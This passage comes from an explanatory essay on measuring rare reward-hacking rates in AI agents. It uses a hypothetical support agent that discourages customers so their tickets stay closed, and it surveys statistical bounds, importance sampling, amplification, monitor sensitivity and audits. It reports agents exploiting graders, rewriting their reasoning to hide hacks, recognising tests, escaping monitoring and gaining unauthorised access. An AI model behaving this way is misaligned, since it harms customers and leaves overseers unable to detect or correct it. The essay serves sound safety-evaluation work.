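A single confirmed hack in the pilot would also favour a hack rate of one in 40,000 over one in 20,000, by about 6 to 1, and it would rule out a rate of zero. The company therefore can't say how strong the evidence is until it has decided which rates it is comparing.

### A hack that occurs at one client

So far, we have assumed that every ticket is a separate chance to see the hack. But hacks can depend on something that many tickets share. Suppose the agent sends its discouraging message at only one of the 200 firms, because that firm's instructions mention a queue for reopened tickets. It sends the message in 1% of the firm's 5,000 monthly tickets, which is 50 hacks a month, or one in every 20,000 tickets across all the firms.

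The company could instead run its canary by giving the agent every ticket from two firms for a month. This again makes 10,000 tickets, but there is a 99% chance (198/200) that neither firm is the affected one and the canary is clean, compared with 61% for independent tickets. A pilot at twenty firms has a 90% chance of missing the hack, compared with 0.7% for the same number of independent tickets. Running the pilot at the same twenty firms for a year would produce twelve times as many tickets, but the chance of missing the hack would still be 90%.

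The canary is more likely to include the hack if it takes 1% of the customers at every firm. About 50 of its tickets then come from the affected firm, and the chance that none contains the hack is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% again. But a canary spread this thinly loses the advantage of support managers who see the agent's work all day, so a company may want to run both a thin canary and a concentrated pilot.

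If hacks may be confined to particular clients, the company should calculate its bound by counting firms. Suppose an affected firm always shows the hack within a month. After a clean pilot at twenty firms chosen at random, the company can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that as many as 26 of its 200 clients are affected. After a clean canary at two firms, it can't exclude that as many as 154 are affected.

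The usual correction for this problem is the effective sample size. For n tickets in groups of m,

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two tickets from the same group. It is 0 if the tickets are unrelated and 1 if all tickets in a group have the same outcome. Kaur applies the formula to test suites in which many prompts are variants of one template. With 25 variants of each and a correlation of 0.1, the suite is worth only 29% of its nominal size.

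When groups are large, even a tiny correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. When one firm in 200 has the hack, ρ is only about 0.01, but with 5,000 tickets per firm the denominator is about 51. The pilot's 100,000 tickets then count as about 1,960 independent ones, and the canary's 10,000 count as 196. With these values of n, (1 − p)ⁿ gives a 91% chance that the pilot misses the hack and a 99% chance that the canary does, very close to the results from counting firms.

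The match won't always be so good. The formula describes how correlation affects the spread of an average, and Kaur calls using it for this kind of calculation a heuristic. She recommends that developers report both the exact bound for the raw count and a bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

A clean run gives the company no hacks to study, though, so it can't show how strongly hacks cluster. The company needs other evidence for that estimate, and earlier faults may help. Anthropic's routing bug, for example, tended to hit the same users repeatedly. If past faults at the support company usually affected a few clients badly, it would be reckless to assume that hacks will be spread evenly.

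Developers can also overcount trials by choosing the wrong unit. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 answers, and reported that four prompts had an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and these figures aren't enough to calculate the rate per answer. Kaur also counts a hundred messages from one tester, each building on the last, as one trial. An agent's 200 steps on one task are not 200 independent trials either.

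### What aircraft and car makers learned

Aircraft regulators ask for failure rates far lower than one in 20,000. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

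No feasible test can demonstrate such a rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of over a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

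Fixing faults as they appear is not enough, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a requirement of this kind, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But suppose the versions share a weakness and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failure, and its engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures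 were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. An AI developer who has a second model approve the first one's replies should expect the same problem, especially if the two models had similar training.

Faster testing is more promising. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to wait 16 days for a failure at the same required reliability. They thought this was of little use for flight controls, which receive many inputs a second. AI developers can gain a similar advantage by replaying recorded inputs. But someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

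Twenty years after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test environment and the checking of results mattered more. They also wrote that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. They said their earlier work had often been misread as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

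A canary of just 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have covered 5 million people. If each had one independent conversation and none contained a hack, the upper bound on the hack rate would be 6 in 10 million. For services this large, whether anyone could recognise a hack is a bigger concern than the number of conversations.

The 1993 paper also calculates how long a clean record is likely to last. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model of complete ignorance, the chance of another t hours without one is

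R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is one half. A clean past makes an equally long clean future an even bet.

The same formula applies to tickets. After a clean pilot, the support company would have a 50% chance that the next 100,000 tickets are clean, and the full service handles that many in three days. The chance of a clean first month would be about 9% after the pilot and 1% after a clean canary alone.

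In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the classical bound to calculate how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. This is the rule of three again, 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, and a single fatal crash would lengthen the test. Some of the other comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

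If testing alone can't support the claim, some of the support has to come from evidence gathered before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle, but doubted that the usual evidence was strong enough. If a developer's method has produced n systems that all turned out well, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should give the next system a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of turning out well. After ten successes, the chance of a bad system is still about 8%. Even this assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two programs are. They expected a good track record followed by a long clean test to justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

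Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about cars, because some of their parts are simple enough to check separately. A self-driving car may have a safety subsystem whose main job is to stop the car, and engineers can verify that subsystem with conventional methods even if they can't verify the neural network that drives. This justifies some confidence before road tests begin, so the tests need fewer miles to reach the target, though Zhao and colleagues expect some targets to remain out of reach. Similarly, if ordinary code enforces the support company's rule against closing tickets about lines that carry a medical alarm, an engineer can check that code directly, without waiting for one of those rare tickets to turn up in a pilot.

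## Estimating hack rates too low to observe in a pilot

For each ticket, a clean pilot records only that the agent didn't hack. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the agent may have had a 2% chance of sending its discouraging message on one ticket and a one-in-a-billion chance on another, even though both count as clean. A developer who can measure these chances can estimate hack rates far below the bound that the rule of three gives for the same number of tickets.

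### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability*, p, as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. A developer can estimate p by having the model answer the query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is one fixed sentence, the developer can calculate p with much less computation from the probabilities the model gives to each word, but this leaves out responses that convey the same message in different words.

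Much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high values of p, and a larger deployment will include riskier queries than any in the test. To forecast how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, its logarithm often falls in nearly a straight line:

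ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. The maximum of many random quantities often follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

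Suppose the support company measures p for 1,000 tickets, and the line through the ten highest scores has a = −8.0 and b = −20.1. (These numbers are invented.)

| How rare the ticket is | Score on the line | Chance of the discouraging message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |
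| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.78 | 11% |

The company can also estimate the total number of hacks a month at full scale. Averaging the probabilities along the line gives about 30 from the riskiest 1% of tickets. If the other 99% have an average probability of 2 in 100,000, they add another 20, for a total of 50, which is the agent's real rate. A clean run of 1,000 tickets would only have shown that there were fewer than about 3,000 hacks a month.

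To measure a p of 0.1% by repetition, the company needs thousands of replies to the same ticket. At 10,000 replies per ticket, it would generate 10 million replies. Replaying a million different tickets would take a tenth as many and would produce about 50 hacks anyway. The forecast is therefore most useful when the company can calculate p directly or has few real tickets. To reduce the work, Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries that are unlikely to end up among the ten highest.

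### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues mainly tested their method on misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. They then used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

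Across all the misuse settings, including forecasts from only 100 queries, 72% of the straight-line method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The straight-line method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

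The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer. The average error was a factor of about 1.5 in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. But these forecasts were about choosing an answer from a list, which is very different from hacking a task.

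All these tests drew the evaluation queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of 2,050 others, even though it extrapolated only about eightfold.

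They give two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line has to stay straight beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of input that will turn out riskiest. If a kind of input is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other inputs, and a better fitting method won't fix that.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. But the risk score may then become a new proxy objective. Their score measured only whether the reply began with the password, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later in the reply instead. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, while the original model had leaked the password in 388. A developer who trains on a risk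 score needs a separate check like this one.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another approach, *importance sampling*, is to make the failure happen more often, count it, and correct for the increase. Suppose the company alters a copy of its agent so that it sends the discouraging message in 10% of tickets, then runs the copy on 1,000 recorded tickets and gets about 100 hacks. If the copy was 2,000 times as likely as the real agent to write each of those messages, each counts as 1/2,000 of a hack. The estimated rate for the real agent is therefore 0.05 hacks per 1,000 tickets, or one in 20,000. The company would need about two million tickets to collect 100 hacks from the real agent.

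In general, with N replies x₁, …, x_N from the altered copy, the estimate is

(1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real agent writes reply xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy does. The formula is correct on average provided that the copy can write every hack the real agent can. In practice, it also has to write them often enough to appear in the sample.

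In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe copies of five small open-weight models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. Their method, which used these copies, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Most tests measured how often a model complied with a harmful request. Others measured *hallucination* (inventing facts) and sycophancy. Sycophancy is closer to reward hacking, as the GPT-4o update showed.

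Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift a probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 after a paraphrase. An estimate for one ticket may therefore be a poor guide to another customer's ticket that describes the same broken router in different words.

A developer can also choose inputs on which the model fails more often, instead of altering the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with nine school mathematics problems, turning each into a template with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. A model answered each version several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure. The failures clustered heavily. On one template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b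 came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues found such clusters automatically with the *cross-entropy method*. It begins by sampling every name and number equally often. After each round, it raises the sampling probability of the names and numbers in the problems the model got wrong. After ten rounds, most samples come from the problems the model gets wrong most often. The rest come from the original distribution, so that no problem is ruled out. The developer then weights each failure as in the formula above, with p and q now giving the probability of choosing the problem.

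Most savings were more than twofold, but some settings had none. The largest was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a majority vote over 16 answers. The saving almost disappeared on the same template when the vote was over four answers. Voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are the ones this method can target.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured precisely were higher, at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. When a model made no mistakes in a million samples, they could report only the usual upper bound on its failure rate.

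The support company would face the same difficulty, because the cross-entropy method can't adjust its sampling until it has found a failure, and a first round of 10,000 tickets would probably contain none. But once it has found a few, the method would work very well on a hack confined to one of the 200 client firms. It would shift its sampling toward that firm's tickets, where the agent hacks once in 100 tickets instead of once in 20,000 overall.

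*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of rare failures in steps. The developer keeps the tenth of cases that came closest to failing, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. Four such steps reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this method to a language model's internal activations, which avoids some compute-heavy calculations. The estimate then depends on how well a fitted statistical model describes those activations. Which method performs best also depends on how one measures the computation used.

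### Amplify, locate, estimate

Developers often have an earlier version of a model that fails more often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between two versions to make failures common. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write secure code. In their main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test.

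To *amplify* the failure, they reverse the effect of the security training and keep going. At each step, the probability of the next word u is given by

ln p_α(u) = ln p_M(u) + α[ln p_M(u) − ln p_N(u)] − ln Z,

where M is the model before the training, N is the model after it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values exaggerate whatever the training had suppressed.

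Next, Reichherzer and colleagues *locate* a good value of α. If α is too low, there are no failures to count, and if it is too high, almost every output fails and the rate stops rising. Between these extremes, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with α. They find this range by measuring how far the outputs have moved from M's, so this step needs no labeled outputs.

Finally, they estimate the original rate from one labelled batch. In the main example, they generated 1,024 outputs at α = 4.5, of which 124 (12%) were failures. For each failure, they calculated how quickly its log-probability changes with α. The average is the slope of the line, so they can extend it back to N without measuring a second point.

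If the slope were 1.5, the failure rate of N would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.3 would triple that rate, so small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot over this distance.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled outputs plus the unlabelled search. The comparison included only cases with at least five directly observed failures, so the accuracy at even lower rates is unknown.

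They also applied importance sampling to the same batches. It worked well when the exaggerated model failed in the same ways as the real one. But on one programming task, none of the real model's failing programs appeared among the exaggerated model's failures, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low. The straight-line estimate for that task was only 31% too high, though the straight-line estimates for two other targets were off by factors of five and eight.

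Even a precise estimate can measure the wrong thing. For two versions of the model, all 13 failures in the direct counts were programs that used the safe method for reading a file but did not handle one of its error messages. These programs failed the benchmark's security test without doing anything shown to be unsafe.

### Results on reward hacking

The results above concern misuse, offensive or sycophantic replies, wrong answers and insecure code, none of which is a direct measure of reward hacking. The research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacking itself and got much worse results.

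EleutherAI trained gpt-oss-20b on programming problems with faulty graders and tracked how often it exploited them. To make exploits more common, the researchers trained a second copy of the model to write exploits, then used the opening words of the copy's reasoning to start the original model's reasoning. They weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the original model was to have started with those words on its own.

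Early in training, the model exploited the graders in 0.45% of attempts, but the estimate was 5 in 100 million, about 90,000 times too low. It was too low mainly because the borrowed reasoning openly discussed cheating, whereas 62.5% of the 56 exploits collected at that point had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. In those cases, the model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that exploited the grader. The estimates became roughly right only after exploits were common.

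The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few measurements, the trend perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that did not. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, because it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other things. The researchers also trained the models on examples rather than with the reinforcement learning that usually produces reward hacking.

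*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* provides similar evidence from a small experiment in evaluating new models by reweighting an older model's recorded games. The effective sample size rounded to 0.00 for every hacking model, because the old model had almost never made the moves that the hacking models preferred. The support company would have the same problem if it reweighted the old agent's tickets, which contain no discouraging messages.

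### The support agent's hack, known and unknown

If the company already knows about the discouraging message, perhaps because a support manager spotted one, it can write instructions for a grader that recognises the message and use any of these methods. The agent learned this hack during training, so the company should exaggerate the change that training made instead of reversing it, as Reichherzer and colleagues did for fine-tunes that had made the failure more common. If the estimate is as accurate as most of theirs, it will fall between about 17 and 150 hacks a month. The company should do this on recorded tickets with the tools disconnected, so that an agent altered to misbehave can't reach customers.

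If the hack rate is one in 20,000 tickets, replaying a million tickets is simpler than using the cleverer methods and probably more reliable. Those methods would be more valuable if the company wanted to show that a new version hacks less than once in two million tickets, because showing this directly would take about six million tickets without a hack. But that rate is well below any that Reichherzer and colleagues could check.

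The estimate could also be badly wrong without looking wrong. Suppose a quarter of the hacks mention the back of the queue, and the rest tell customers that the fault has already cleared. If the altered agent writes only the queue message, the company will estimate one hack in 80,000 tickets instead of one in 20,000. The confidence interval may still be narrow because the sample contains plenty of hacks, and the company couldn't tell from the sample that the other kind is missing.

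Now suppose nobody knows about the hack. The company might accurately estimate the rates of insults and invented refunds, but none of those estimates would include the discouraging message. It could estimate the rate of a broader category, such as replies that leave the problem unsolved. But reviewers can't always tell from the text whether the problem was solved, and the agent's honest failures would far outnumber its hacks.

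Amplification might still help the company discover the hack. If an exaggerated version of the agent sends the discouraging message in 10% of tickets, someone who reads 100 of its replies will see about ten, and may well wonder why the agent keeps mentioning the queue. The company could then name the behaviour and start estimating how often the real agent does it. But if one firm's instructions trigger the hack and the company tests the agent only on other firms' tickets, even the exaggerated agent may never write the message.

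## Detectors, audits and holdout groups

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that every hack was recorded. The same assumption is often reasonable for crashes, because a crashed program usually writes an error to a log. But a hack leaves evidence that looks like success, such as a ticket that stays closed.

Training also tends to make hacks rarer if the training score penalises them, so those that remain are mostly ones the score doesn't register. A monitor that checks the same quantities as the score will probably miss them too, as OpenAI's user ratings did with GPT-4o.

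### The bound with an imperfect detector

*Detector sensitivity* is the share of actual hacks that the monitoring records as hacks. Call it s. If each ticket has probability p of containing a hack, and the monitoring independently catches each hack with probability s, then a ticket produces a recorded hack with probability ps. The chance of a clean record after n tickets is

P(no recorded hack) = (1 − ps)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nps).

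Setting this to 5% and solving for p, as for the rule of three, gives

p_U ≈ 3/(ns).

If the detector has 50% sensitivity, the 10,000-ticket canary provides as much evidence as 5,000 tickets checked by a perfect detector. Even if it finds no hacks, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000 tickets, or 600 hacks a month at full scale.

| Sensitivity | Hacks a month allowed by a clean canary | Hacks a month allowed by a clean pilot | Chance that the pilot records none of the agent's hacks |
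|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 30 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 600 | 60 | 8% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 300 | 61% |
| 1% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 100% |

The formula assumes that the detector is equally good at catching every kind of hack. If kind i occurs at rate pᵢ and the detector catches a share sᵢ of it, a clean record limits only the weighted sum:

Σ pᵢsᵢ ≤ 3/n, approximately.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of messages about the back of the queue but no false all-clears, which are messages that wrongly say the fault has cleared. A test with 90 queue messages and 10 false all-clears would put its sensitivity at 81%, and the company would calculate that there could be up to 370 hacks a month despite a clean canary. But the agent could send any number of false all-clears and the canary would still look clean. To calculate an upper limit on all hacks, the company has to use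 the detector's lowest sensitivity to any kind of hack, and it doesn't know the sensitivity for kinds it hasn't thought of.

### Measuring sensitivity

The usual method is to plant hacks and count how many the monitoring catches. The company could write discouraging messages into recorded tickets and mix them with ordinary ones. If the monitoring catches 10 out of 20, the estimate is 50%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 30%, and a clean canary would then allow almost 1,000 hacks a month. With 100 caught out of 200, the lower limit rises to 44% and the canary allows about 680. (These figures combine two 95% bounds, so the overall confidence could be as low as 90%.)

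The company also has to decide what counts as a hack. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies how to train monitors for coding models, labels shortcut attempts separately from successful exploits, in which a program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. A failed shortcut counts only as an attempt. A detector's sensitivity to attempts can therefore differ from its sensitivity to successes, and a developer who reports a single figure should specify which it is.

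Developers can also test a detector on incidents they already know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which also involved internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This second scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

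Catching all four known cases gives a lower limit of 47% on sensitivity if the cases are independent. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of mistake, a connection to the open internet that should not have existed. If they count as one case, the lower limit is 5%.

The fourth incident also shows that a detector can fail because it isn't given the relevant transcripts. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor detects 80% of the hacks in the traffic it receives, but receives only 75% of the traffic, its overall sensitivity is 60%, or lower if agents misbehave more in the unmonitored part. METR also found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds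 of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

Planted cases are also limited to the hacks people can imagine. People often write the monitor's instructions from the same list, so the test tends to make the monitor look better than it is. Asking a model to produce the hacks doesn't fully solve this, because a model that recognises the test may cheat more openly than it would in real work, or not at all. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

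### How well monitors catch reward hacking

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, measured how much a monitor's performance depends on knowing the hack. An agent had to match a set of orders with their delivery records. Its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without the evidence. In 60 runs, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted these hacks 14 times and failed honestly 35 times.

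The best test of a monitor is whether it can distinguish hacks from honest failures, since both can leave the agent with a higher score than it deserves. With one set of instructions, a second copy of Llama caught 13 of the 14 hacks but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another set, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 hacks. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 hacks and flagged one honest failure. With only 14 hacks, the estimate of Gemini's sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 39% to 84%.

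Kezendirane then tried a hack that the instructions did not name. The agent raised the completed share by adding extra orders to the list and completing those. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 scripted examples and none of another 25. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but did not classify them as manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. If the support company's monitor did equally badly on the discouraging message, the company could treat the monitor's log as clean even though it was full of accurate descriptions of that message.

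The small monitor flagged all 25 of the later examples and none of 25 honest lookalikes. But its explanations described things that had not happened, so it's hard to know whether it would catch the next unfamiliar hack. A simple two-rule program caught all 14 known hacks with one false alarm. Where developers can describe a hack exactly, they should probably use a rule and keep the monitor for everything else.

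Other measurements vary widely with the task. Kezendirane cites Gabor and colleagues (2025), who found the best models very effective as judges on unambiguous programming problems. In a coding benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues (2026), the best model detected 63% of hacks when it could compare several attempts and 45% when it couldn't. Martin and Roger (2026) found that monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity. A test with short planted examples could therefore badly overstate how well a monitor will perform on a long task.

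Many monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which can reveal an intention that the actions alone don't show. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that recent serious incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. As with OpenAI's long-running model, we can't tell from the known incidents how many others left no evidence.

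*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, using models whose training had rewarded the wrong thing. These models hacked at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task. The monitor erred mainly by missing hacks. On coding tasks, it did better when the reasoning included a draft of the solution and worse when training had reduced the reasoning to short, uninformative phrases. On a task of judging answers, a stronger monitor caught no more hacks, because the models rarely mentioned the bias affecting their judgements.

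An average can hide this dependence on what the model writes. *A False Average* (2026) had another model rewrite the reasoning behind known hacks to read like honest engineering, leaving every action unchanged. Most hacks may be obvious from the actions, but the monitor depends on the reasoning to catch a minority. If a monitor catches 85 of 100 hacks from actions alone and 10 more from reasoning, its sensitivity is 95% only as long as the agent keeps describing its hacks in its reasoning.

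### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR in October 2026 Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

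The sensitivity problem applies here to a whole body of evidence. If Anthropic would probably have written much the same report had the risk been higher, the report does little to distinguish a low risk from a higher one. METR could still agree with the conclusion for a separate reason, the limits on the models' abilities.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. They did not estimate a sensitivity, so the review provides no number to use in 3/(ns). A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised similar doubts and questioned whether the company's evaluations would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning in Claude Opus 4.

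### Correcting a cheap detector with a random audit

Even a good monitor can raise many false alarms. Suppose the support agent honestly fails on 10% of its million monthly tickets, and the company's monitor matches Gemini's results on known hacks. The monitor will catch about 32 of the 50 hacks and flag about 2,900 honest failures, which is about 90 false alarms for each hack caught. The company therefore can't treat the number of flags as the number of hacks. Checking only the flagged tickets would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't show which hacks the monitor had missed.

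A random audit can correct both errors. The company phones a random sample of customers with flagged tickets and another sample with unflagged ones, and asks whether their problems were solved. This checks the intended objective directly. Then it scales up each result to the size of its group. In an invented pilot, the auditors look for *false closures*, tickets that stayed closed although the problem remained:

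| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Customers phoned | 500 | 2,000 |
| False closures found | 200 | 8 |
| Estimated total | 2,000 | 380 |

The estimate is

5,000 × 200/500 + 95,000 × 8/2,000 = 2,380

false closures, or 2.4% of the tickets, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,040 to 2,720. The company also learns that the detector's sensitivity to false closures is about 84% (2,000 out of 2,380). This figure comes from real cases, including any kinds that nobody thought to plant.

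With the detector, the audit needs 2,500 calls, while a simple random sample would need about 7,700 to reach the same precision. A poor detector would save fewer calls, but the estimate would still be right on average because the audit covers both groups. This requires that the samples are random and that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Customers who have given up on the company may well ignore its calls, so the auditors should keep trying them rather than replace them with people who are easier to reach.

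A false closure isn't necessarily a hack, since the agent may have made an honest mistake and the customer may have been too busy to complain, so auditors have to read the messages and ask why the customer didn't come back. Suppose they do this for all 2,000 unflagged tickets in the sample and find no discouraging messages. By the rule of three, the other unflagged tickets could still contain hacks at a rate as high as 3 in 2,000, or about 1,400 a month at full scale, although the real number is at most 50.

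So a company that doesn't trust its detector can count only the tickets it has audited. Anthropic's much larger scan would have the same problem. If auditors read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not pass on, and found no incidents, the full set could still contain about 140,000. Random audits are good at measuring how often a proxy fails for ordinary reasons. For very rare hacks, auditors do better to sample suspicious tickets more heavily, such as those where a customer who usually replies went silent, and give each one less weight in the estimate. They still need to sample every kind of ticket sometimes, in case the hacks don't look suspicious.

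### What to write down about each failure

Once an audit has found failures, the company has to decide how much detail to record about them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that recording only the number of failures can lead to dangerous overconfidence. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should.

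In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions. The assessor then derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results. This is a safe way to handle missing detail when the monitor has never failed, because there are no failures to classify.

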